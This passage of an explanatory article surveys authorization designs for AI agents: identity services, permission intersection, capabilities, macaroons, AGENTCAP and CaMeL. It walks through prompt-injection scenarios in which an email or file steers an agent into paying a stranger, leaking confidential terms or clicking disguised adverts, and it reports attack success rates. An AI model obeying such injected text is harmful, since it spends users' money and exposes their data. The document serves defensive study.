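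which grows with every person who authorises it. The company could avoid this by giving each employee a separate assistant, or by recording which person each session serves and checking that person's permissions. Ibrahim and Li do describe a session as working under a specific delegation, but the session record in their published model identifies only the agent.

### What does Google's Agent Identity change?

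Google has made a smaller change that customers can already use. Its Agent Identity makes each agent a principal in the same IAM service that manages employees and service accounts. Google Cloud gives the agent a unique name, based on an open standard for identifying software, and a certificate that proves its identity. The certificate lasts 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically.

This removes several of the faults in older service accounts. Agents do not share an identity by default, so an administrator can give the payroll agent a permission without giving it to the opening-hours agent. Developers cannot create long-lived keys for an agent, so there are none to leak. Other principals cannot impersonate the agent, so they cannot acquire its permissions the way the download-link agent acquired those of the account it signed for. Each agent has its own certificate, whereas one credential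 in Microsoft's Entra Agent ID can cover hundreds of agents.

Google binds the agent's access tokens to its certificate by default, which protects against token theft but not against malicious code inside the agent's environment. Developers can turn this protection off if agents need to share tokens, though Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* strongly discourages doing so. For outside services, a separate credential manager stores keys and users' tokens. In some configurations, a gateway adds the user's credential to the request, so the agent never sees the credential.

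The default permissions are also narrower. An agent can use its own logs, conversations, memories and code environments, along with the models it needs. The older default on Vertex AI gave an agent access to every stored file in the project.

Administrators can also set a principal access boundary, which limits the resources an agent may reach whatever roles it holds. Let $G(a)$ be the operations that the agent's roles allow, $N(a)$ those that a policy explicitly denies, and $B(a)$ the resources inside its boundary. Then

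$$P(a) = \{(o,r) \in G(a) \setminus N(a) : r \in B(a)\}$$

A boundary around the weather team's folder keeps a weather agent out of payroll even if somebody mistakenly gives the agent a role that can read every file in the organisation. But the boundary doesn't restrict what the agent does inside the folder, so an agent with permission to delete the team's files can delete all of them.

Agent Identity does not change how agents get their roles. An administrator still grants them through ordinary IAM, usually before anyone knows what a user will ask the agent to do. The administrator can also grant a role to all the agents in a project or an organisation, including agents that do not exist yet. Google suggests using these broad grants for common needs, such as writing logs, and granting access to data one agent at a time. This is sensible, but a hurried administrator can just as easily give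 every future agent access to the data.

Giving each agent a separate identity makes narrow permissions possible, but somebody still has to work out what each agent needs. Google Cloud therefore overstates the benefit when it says that separate identities "eliminate over-permissioned agents".

When an agent works for a user, Google's logs can show both identities, which helps investigators afterwards. But when the agent reads Google Cloud data on its own authority, IAM checks the agent's roles rather than the user's. An employee who isn't allowed to read a file could therefore ask an agent that is allowed to read it, unless the agent's developers add their own check.

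### Limiting an agent to permissions that everyone in the chain has

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes checking the user and every agent involved. When Ana asks a main agent for something and the main agent calls a finance subagent, the access system would treat all three as one "composite principal". This is an ordered list of everyone the authority has passed through, with the permissions each had and when they expire. Whoever delegates at each step signs that step, so an agent cannot secretly rewrite the list.

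The chain may do only what every member may do. For a user $u$ and agents $a_1$ to $a_n$, leaving out expired permissions, the result is

$$P^* = P(u) \cap P(a_1) \cap \cdots \cap P(a_n)$$

Suppose Ana, the main agent and the finance subagent have these permissions:

| Principal | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Ana | Read invoices; edit calendar; pay suppliers |
| Main agent | Read invoices; edit calendar; pay suppliers; read salaries |
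| Finance subagent | Pay suppliers; read salaries |

Only one permission appears in all three rows, so

$$P^* = \{\text{pay suppliers}\}$$

If Ana asks for everyone's salaries, the access system denies the request because she lacks permission to read them, even though both agents have it. Sharing the agents with Ben would not help her, because the list for this request contains Ana and not Ben. The subagent also cannot edit Ana's calendar, because it lacks that permission itself.

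Now suppose an email in Ana's inbox persuades the main agent to pay a stranger, and the main agent passes the request to the subagent. The access system allows the payment because Ana, the main agent and the subagent may all pay suppliers. The outsider who wrote the email has no permissions, but they influenced the decision only through text that the model read. Nobody delegated anything to or from them, so they do not appear on the list.

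Tallam writes that limiting each delegation in this way prevents the confused deputy problem. It stops a user from borrowing the agent's rights, as happened in Hardy's story. But Tallam acknowledges that an injected instruction fails only if it needs a permission that someone in the chain lacks. An agent that shares most of its user's permissions, as a personal assistant often does, therefore gets little protection from the intersection.

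Delegating fewer permissions would help. Tallam's model allows each delegator to pass on less than it has, so Ana could give the main agent only the right to read invoices while it prepares a summary. The intersection would then be empty at the finance subagent, and the payment would fail. But a person or program has to turn "summarise the invoices" into that narrower set of permissions before the agent opens the email. If Ana instead asks the agent to pay the month's invoices, it needs the payment permission, and the attack becomes possible again.

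If every agent had only the permissions passed to it in this way, each agent's set would be a subset of the previous agent's, and the intersection would be the last agent's set. The intersection matters most when agents also have standing permissions of their own, as they do on today's cloud platforms.

Taking the intersection of permissions can also block legitimate work. Config Connector's developers and the students who use the grade-keeping program have no permissions of their own on the resources involved, so the intersection would be empty.

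Tallam adds rules that depend on what has already happened in a session. An agent that has read a confidential document might lose the right to send messages outside the company until the session ends. An ordinary access check looks at one request at a time, so it would allow both the reading and the sending, each of which may be harmless on its own. This rule can stop an outsider from directing the agent to leak the document. It would also stop Ana from sending a customer a harmless reply in the same session, so the company would need a way for her to approve exceptions.

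Tallam considers existing policy software inadequate for agents but would keep it for the decisions it handles well and add a layer around it. In tests of a prototype, the core of that layer applied the permission limits correctly every time and took only a few microseconds per decision. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with working agents and supports its main security properties only with informal arguments.

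### Can anyone check the combined policies?

Each of these adaptations adds rules to a system that may already have thousands. An administrator might want a program that checks them all and confirms that the opening-hours agent can never read salaries.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that no program can answer this kind of question for every access system. It described a system as a grid, with a row for each principal, a column for each object, and the principal's rights to the object in each cell. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the grid by adding or removing rights, or by creating or deleting principals and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

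Harrison and colleagues went beyond checking who can read a file today, which is easy, and asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell of the access matrix that did not have it before. They called a system safe for that right if none could. Since sharing files is often useful, they suggested leaving trusted people out of the test and checking whether the others could spread the right without their help.

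Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no program can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access system that imitates any Turing machine:

1. Each principal stands for one cell of the tape, and ownership links each cell to the next.
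2. A principal's rights to itself record the symbol in its cell. An extra right marks the machine's current position and state.
3. Each command changes these rights exactly as one step of the machine would change the tape. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new principal.
4. A chosen right appears in the grid only if the machine reaches its final state.

A program that could decide safety for every access system could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no program can do. For at least one fixed set of commands, no program can decide safety from every starting grid, so writing a separate program for each access system would not solve the problem either.

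In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects its main result. One was in a proof about systems whose commands each perform a single operation, and the other was in an argument connecting two versions of the safety question. They also extended the main result to the version an administrator would probably care about most, which is whether a particular principal could ever gain a particular right to a particular object.

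Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, because a program may still be able to determine safety for a particular system or a restricted class of systems. For example, safety becomes decidable if no command can create anything new, although the calculation may take too long to be practical. This exception is of little help to administrators of cloud platforms, which constantly create accounts and resources.

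Automated policy analysis usually answers a narrower question about the policies as they are now. Let $A$ be the set of requests that the current policies allow and $F$ the set that the company wants to forbid. The program tries to prove that

$$A \cap F = \varnothing$$

If $F$ contains every request by a public-facing agent to read salary data, a proof covers all such requests, including ones nobody thought to test. If the proof fails, the program can often show a request that gets through. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, for instance, translates policies into logical formulas to find resources that outsiders can reach. The same method can compare two versions of a policy and check whether the new one allows anything the old one did not.

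Such a proof applies only until somebody changes the policies, but the company can check who may change them. If the analysis shows that no agent can grant roles, create credentials or edit policies, the remaining risk comes from the people and ordinary programs that can. The company can rerun the analysis before each change takes effect.

Tallam's rule that a delegation can never add permissions also makes it easier to answer some questions about which permissions agents could later gain. If Ana isn't allowed to read salaries, no chain of agents working for her can gain that permission, however long it grows. A program can check this without trying every possible chain. An administrator could still give Ana the permission directly, so the proof covers delegation but not every other change.

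Overlays raise a similar issue. Ibrahim and Li's proof covers the access that follows from the system's delegation records. A component of their design adds and removes those records while agents work, so the company also has to control who can make that component add a record.

An agent can sometimes do more than its own permissions allow by acting through other programs. An analysis of the AgentCore starter toolkit's role might have found no permission to read salaries, because the opening-hours agent could reach them only through another agent's code interpreter. A better analysis would follow such links and assume that each program does whatever its caller asks. Finding no path to the salaries under that assumption would be reassuring, but a path it did find might still be harmless, because the program in the middle might refuse the request. Harrison and colleagues expected useful tests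 to work this way, proving some systems safe and leaving others undecided.

The analysis also has to cover every system a request passes through. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it elsewhere, and that a rule about who may receive it must still apply after the agent passes it to another agent or tool. Someone checking Kubernetes and Google Cloud separately could have found each system's policies correct and still missed the route through Config Connector. Ibrahim and Li combined the access rules of GitHub and Google Drive into one model for their coding example, but left a rigorous method for combining several policies to future work.

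### NIST's plan to adapt existing standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidelines many companies follow, has also started by trying to adapt existing systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The candidates include OAuth, MCP, and the standard on which Google based its agent names. The project would use commercially available products and eventually produce a practical guide.

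The proposal would link agents to the people they work for, control what those agents may do, and record their actions. It would also track where prompts and other data came from, so that an access system could check their source before allowing an action. That could help with the injected payment, because the tracking data might show the payment service that a stranger's email had prompted the request. Booth and colleagues did not explain how to track sources reliably once a model has mixed the email with Ana's instructions.

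They considered much unsettled and asked the public how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds. The project would begin with agents inside companies and leave out those from untrusted outside sources, in which case no single organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses.

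The comment period closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November, reported more than 600 formal responses. It still described the demonstration project as planned.

NIST has published related work in the meantime. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations protect identity and access tokens from misuse. In October, Booth (2026) continued a series on agent identity and authorization with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Companies deploying agents now can use the token guidelines but will have to wait for NIST's worked example of how the standards fit together.

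## What would capability-based permissions change?

The adapted systems still decide whether to allow a request by looking up the requester's permissions. In a capability system, a program instead presents a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants specific rights to it. The system doesn't need to identify the program or look it up in a list.

Shapiro's *Thinking About Capabilities* (2004) credits the term "capability" to Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966). In their design, the operating system kept a list of capabilities for each running computation. A program could use an entry by giving its position in the list, but it could not write entries, so it could not invent a capability it had not been given.

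Miller and colleagues argue that access lists and capability lists differ in how programs refer to resources and how permissions change. The two can look equivalent in a grid like the one Harrison and colleagues used, where an access list is one resource's column and a capability list is one principal's row, because the grid leaves out those differences. Administrators have to keep the names on access lists up to date, so they usually list people or accounts. A capability system can treat every running copy of a program separately, so two copies of an agent can have different permissions without an administrator registering either of them.

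Most capability systems also control how permissions spread. In what Miller and colleagues call the object-capability model, a program can send messages only to programs for which it has a capability. A main agent would therefore need capabilities for both a subagent and an inbox before it could give the subagent access to the inbox.

### Hardy's compiler with capabilities

At Tymshare, the customer supplied the name of the billing file and the compiler supplied the permission to write to it. With capabilities, the compiler would work like this:

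1. The engineers give the compiler a capability to write to the statistics file, and no access to the rest of the directory.
2. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to write to one of their own files.
3. The compiler writes statistics using the first capability and debugging output using the second.

A customer who knows the billing file's name still has no capability for it, so they can't pass one to the compiler. The statistics file is safe for the same reason. The compiler doesn't need to check the customer's permissions or switch identities, and there is no gap between checking permissions and opening the file.

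Tymshare's repair let a program choose between two authorities. Capabilities let it choose among any number, and they also work through intermediaries. If the customer asks a scheduling service to run the compiler overnight, the service can pass the customer's capability along with the job, and the compiler will write to the right file.

The compiler's programmers still have to use each capability for its intended purpose. If the compiler also wrote the bills, it would need a capability for the billing file, and a programmer who carelessly used that capability for debugging output would destroy the records again.

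### Capsicum

Miller and colleagues consider Unix file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities. When a program opens a file by name, the operating system gives it a descriptor, a number that refers to the open file and allows only the kind of access the program requested. However, access lists control the channels that programs use to pass descriptors to each other, and a program can also open more files by name using its ambient authority.

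Capsicum, introduced by Robert Watson and colleagues in 2010 and now part of the FreeBSD operating system, lets a program give up its access to the system's shared directory of names. The program starts normally, opens the files it needs, and then enters "capability mode", which it cannot leave. From then on, it can use the descriptors it has or receives, but it cannot open anything new by giving a path from the shared directory. Capsicum also lets a program restrict what each descriptor allows.

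Developers can convert programs one at a time because unconverted programs continue to run as before. Watson and colleagues adapted the Chromium web browser with about 100 lines of code. An agent would be harder to convert than a program whose required files are known when it starts. A helper program could open files for the agent later, but someone would have to decide which requests the helper should accept.

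### Macaroons

Capsicum relies on one operating system to protect the capabilities. Agents often use services on other companies' computers, so their permissions have to be sent as data. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes tokens whose permissions a holder can restrict further but not expand.

The service that issues a macaroon keeps a secret key $K$ and gives the macaroon an identifier $\mathit{id}$. It then calculates a signature with HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a code that nobody can feasibly calculate without the key. Each new restriction $c_i$ changes the signature:

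$$s_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \mathit{id}), \qquad s_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

The macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the last signature. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a service that stores data in numbered chunks. A holder with full access first restricts the macaroon to chunks 100 to 500, then to reading:

$$s_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_0, \text{“chunk is from 100 to 500”})$$

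$$s_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(s_1, \text{“operation is read”})$$

The holder can add a restriction without contacting the service. Someone who receives the final macaroon has the signature $s_2$ but cannot work backwards to the earlier signature $s_1$, so they cannot remove the second restriction. The service knows the secret key $K$, so it can recalculate the chain and confirm that the signature matches. It then checks that the request satisfies every restriction. Adding "operation is write" would not help the holder, because no request could satisfy both that and "operation is read".

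Suppose Ana's email service supports macaroons. Before her software gives the main agent access for the invoice summary, it adds three restrictions:

- the operation is read;
- the inbox is the invoice inbox;
- the time is before 10:15.

The agent can then read the invoices, but it cannot delete them, open her personal inbox or read them again in the afternoon. Before asking a subagent to extract the total from one email, it can restrict the macaroon to that message. If the stranger's email leads the main agent to request a payment, the agent has no token that the payment service will accept. As with OAuth, this protection works only if the company removes the finance subagent's own permission to pay.

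A macaroon can also require proof from another service. If Ana does want the invoices paid, her software could give the agent a payment macaroon that works only with proof from an approval service. After Ana confirmed a payment, that service could issue a short-lived proof restricted to the amount and account she approved. The payment service would then have evidence that Ana approved that specific payment, which an ordinary OAuth token doesn't provide.

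Macaroons have practical disadvantages. Normally only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the secret key. In slides on macaroons, Madden (2024) shows that they can include OAuth's usual scope, audience and expiry as restrictions, but lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use them. A company could use macaroons more easily between its own services than with every supplier's software.

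### AGENTCAP

In November 2026, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, applied capabilities to individual tool calls. AGENTCAP sits between an agent and its MCP tools and handles each call in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a call and gives a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine checks the purpose, the agent's recent behaviour, the capabilities it already has, and the source of sensitive details such as a payment recipient.
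3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token for that agent, session, action and resource, with a time limit and a maximum number of uses.
4. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool.

In the banking policy, a payment token expires after 30 seconds and works only once. The agent must already have a capability to check the balance, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. AGENTCAP would therefore block a payment to an account mentioned only in a stranger's email.

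An agent can pass a token to another agent if the policy allows it. Let $a$ be the token's action, $r$ its resource, $b$ its remaining uses, $e$ its expiry time and $d$ the number of times agents may still pass it on. With primes for the new token, it must satisfy

$$a' = a,\quad r' = r,\quad b' \le b,\quad e' \le e,\quad d' < d$$

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on two collections of prompt injection attacks, AgentDojo (949 attacked tasks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacked tasks). The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the agents still completed the user's task.

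| Test and model | Attacks succeeding, without → with AGENTCAP | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 69.92% |

AGENTCAP reduced task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points when there was no attack. It rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session. Each enforcement step that was timed took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

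These are strong results, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once and did not include attackers who adapt to AGENTCAP. They fixed the policies before running the tests, but wrote them after reading the descriptions of the benchmark's tools and user tasks. A company would know less in advance about what its employees might ask for. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the policy did not protect a particular detail or label a source as untrusted. Others needed only a misleading text reply to succeed, which a check on tool calls cannot stop.

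The trust rules could also block legitimate payments. An agent starts with a default trust score of 0.8, which is also the minimum the banking policy requires for payments. A refused call multiplies the score by 0.7, so one refusal lowers it to 0.56. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could make payments again. An outsider might be able to cause this delay by provoking a single refusal.

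AGENTCAP's security also depends less on its tokens than its name suggests. Hardy's customer would give the compiler a capability they already had, whereas AGENTCAP's policy engine creates one after deciding that a call is acceptable. The source check would stop the stranger's payment even without tokens. The benchmark results do not show how much protection the tokens add to these policy checks.

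### CaMeL's capabilities are labels on data

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), using one model to plan and another to read untrusted material. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. The reading model can summarise an email or find a number in it, but it cannot call tools. If Ana asks for a summary of her emails, the program fetches them, has the reading model summarise them and returns the result. An email from a stranger can influence the summary but cannot add a payment step to the program.

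CaMeL also labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may receive it, as Krti Tallam and Emma Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, explain. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities. When the program combines two values, the result depends on the sources of both:

$$\mathrm{src}(f(x,y)) = \mathrm{src}(x) \cup \mathrm{src}(y)$$

Before each tool call, CaMeL checks the labels against a policy. The policy might let Ana see an account number from a stranger's email but block payments to that account.

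In CaMeL, capabilities are labels on data that limit where the data may go. A classical capability instead belongs to a program and lets it do something, so a program that loses one can do less. But if data loses its CaMeL label, it may be able to go further than it should.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that CaMeL labels a variable only if the step that changes it runs, even though a step that does not run can also reveal private information. The paper presents an alternative, with machine-checked proofs that its interpreter tracks these information flows correctly.

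They also reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs (37.5%) with each model, about half as many as with the checks off. Their own agent, Randori, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Randori can explicitly mark untrusted information as acceptable, which lets it complete more tasks.

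In both successful attacks, an attacker replaced a file's contents with a malicious payment request, and a user then asked the agent to make the payment described in the file. The agent had permission to pay and followed the user's instruction. Correct labels could show that the account number came from the file, but the user had asked the agent to use that file.

CaMeL's protection also weakens when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built teams in which every agent used CaMeL. A main agent could keep untrusted text away from its own planning model but then include that text in its instructions to a subagent, whose planning model would read it as a trusted request. The same handover went wrong in the invoice example. The researchers proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any such team with at least one source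 of untrusted data has this weakness.

Their successor, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data to the subagent separately. The subagent's planning model never sees the data, and the labels stay attached when the data moves between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used ordinary CaMeL, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. They did not turn on any policies for the data labels, so these results come from separating instructions from data. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which suggests the attacks were not very difficult for the strongest models to resist.

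On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. The loss was smaller for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. For example, if an invoice turns out to be missing a page, the agent can ask for it only if its plan already allows for that.

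*CaMeLoT* (2026) combines CaMeL with temporal logic, a way of stating rules about the order of events, to help verify programs before they run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps to the plan but could still steer the agent between existing ones, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent expected to close.

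### Can anyone take a capability back?

Miller and colleagues point out that the access a capability provides can be cut off, even though nobody can remove the capability itself from a program that has it. This answers the frequent criticism that capabilities cannot be revoked. For example, Ana could give the agent a capability for a small forwarding program that passes the agent's requests to the inbox, and keep a second capability that switches the forwarding program off. Once she uses the second capability, the agent's capability no longer gives access to the inbox, and neither do any copies the agent gave to others.

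In a 2015 mailing-list discussion, Jerry Leichter praised their paper but thought it "cheats a bit" by answering such objections with extensions to the capability model. The complaint seems unfair for revocation, since the forwarding method David Redell described in 1974 uses only ordinary programs and capabilities. Miller and Shapiro argue that supposed proofs against capabilities went wrong by considering only how permissions are arranged. The forwarding program's behaviour makes revocation possible.

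Macaroons can instead expire within seconds or require fresh proof from a service that tracks revocations. Either method makes the agent depend on another service, which must issue new tokens or confirm the old ones are still valid.

Access lists are still better at showing who may use a resource. An administrator can open the salary database's list and read the names, whereas capabilities for the database may be spread across many programs. A company could record every macaroon it issues, but holders can create narrower versions and pass them on without telling anyone, so the record would not show everyone who has access.

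### Can someone steal a capability?

Critics also worried that programs could pass capabilities to anyone. Miller and colleagues reply that most capability systems keep capabilities separate from ordinary data and let programs pass them only through channels they already have. A program that can send text to another program may therefore be unable to send it a capability. Miller and colleagues accept the criticism for systems in which capabilities are more like keys that anyone can copy.

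Macaroons and ordinary access tokens are closer to copyable keys, so this reply does not apply to them. If an agent's token appears in the text its model reads, an injected instruction might cause the model to put it in an email. The software around the model should therefore store the token and attach it to calls itself. Issuers can also restrict a macaroon to one network address, and AGENTCAP accepts a token only from the agent and session it was issued for. Neither measure stops malicious code that has taken control of the agent, but a narrow, short-lived token limits what that code can do.

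### Who chooses such narrow permissions?

On an ordinary computer, people can grant a capability without thinking about permissions. When Ana selects a file in an "open" window, her choice can both identify the file and give the program access to it. Asking an agent to "deal with the invoices" is less precise, because someone has to decide whether that includes paying them. If a model decides after reading the emails, they may already have misled it.

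Asking Ana to approve every step would wear her out. Tallam and Miller warn of prompt fatigue, in which people approve warnings without reading them. They suggest that CaMeL allow low-risk reading after a basic check, ask for simple confirmation of some changes to the user's own files, and require stronger approval for payments and emails. Ana would then get fewer questions, but reading can still cause harm if the agent later sends the information elsewhere.

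Companies can write policies in advance, but these become hard to maintain. Tallam and Miller expect large organisations to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules across hundreds of tools. Even AGENTCAP's sample customer-service policy, which covered only eight capabilities, contained two rules that together made it impossible to delete a customer. AGENTCAP's analysis program found the conflict before deployment, but such a program can't determine whether the company wanted the agent to delete customers.

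### What about services that accept only broad credentials?

Many older services do not support macaroons or any other kind of capability. An accounting system might accept only a key that gives access to every account. A company can put a program called a broker in front of the system to hold this broad key and accept narrow capabilities from agents. An agent could present a capability to read one account, and the broker would use the broad key to fetch that account.

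The broker is a deputy, so its programmers must ensure that the capability determines how it uses the key. If the broker accepted any valid capability and then fetched whichever account the agent named, it would repeat the compiler's mistake. The broker is also a valuable target, because an attacker who controls it can use the broad key directly. Birgisson and colleagues add that sending requests through an intermediary causes delays and requires everyone to trust the intermediary.

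A broker can still be a considerable improvement over giving every agent the broad key. The company then has one program to protect, and that program's code can be much simpler than an agent's. But the narrow capabilities are pointless if an agent can bypass the broker, for example by using an old copy of the broad key in its configuration file.

### Choosing the wrong valid capability

Gallo argues that possessing a capability does not show that a particular request justifies using it. He accepts that capabilities prevent Hardy's original problem when the customer passes one directly to the compiler. The problem can return if a program keeps a capability and later uses it for an unrelated request. The service receives a valid capability both times. Macaroons have the same weakness unless their restrictions tie them to the request.

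Suppose Ana asks an agent to send a supplier's confidential discount terms to her finance team and a payment confirmation to a competing supplier. She gives it two capabilities, $c_F$ for sending messages to the finance team and $c_S$ for sending messages to the competitor. The competitor's email contains a hidden instruction, and the agent uses $c_S$ to send the discount terms. The messaging service checks only that

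$$c_S \text{ is valid}$$

and delivers the message. The agent had no excess permission, since it needed both capabilities for the work Ana requested. It simply chose the wrong one.

Hardy's compiler could avoid this mistake because its programmers decided in advance which capability to use for each kind of output. An agent's model makes that choice again for each message, and the competitor's text can affect it. CaMeL could help because the planning model would choose the recipients before any model read the email, and a label on the discount terms could stop the system from sending them to the competitor.

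Gallo's proposed remedy, Proof-of-Continuity, allows authority only to shrink from step to step, as in the safe chain in the invoice example, and requires each step to prove that it continues the previous one. If Ana started the two messages as separate requests, the finance request would not include $c_S$, so the agent could not use it to send the discount terms. But if she asked for both messages in one request, the chain would start with both capabilities, and Proof-of-Continuity would not prevent the mistake. Gallo also leaves the method of proving continuity to other work. He acknowledges that a misled program might present an action that someone else prompted as one it started itself, and so begin a new chain with its own authority.

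A company can get some of the same benefit by giving each message to a separate agent. One would receive the discount terms and $c_F$, and the other would receive the payment details and $c_S$. The company would have to divide the work before any agent read the competitor's email, because a main agent misled by that email could give the discount terms to the agent with $c_S$.
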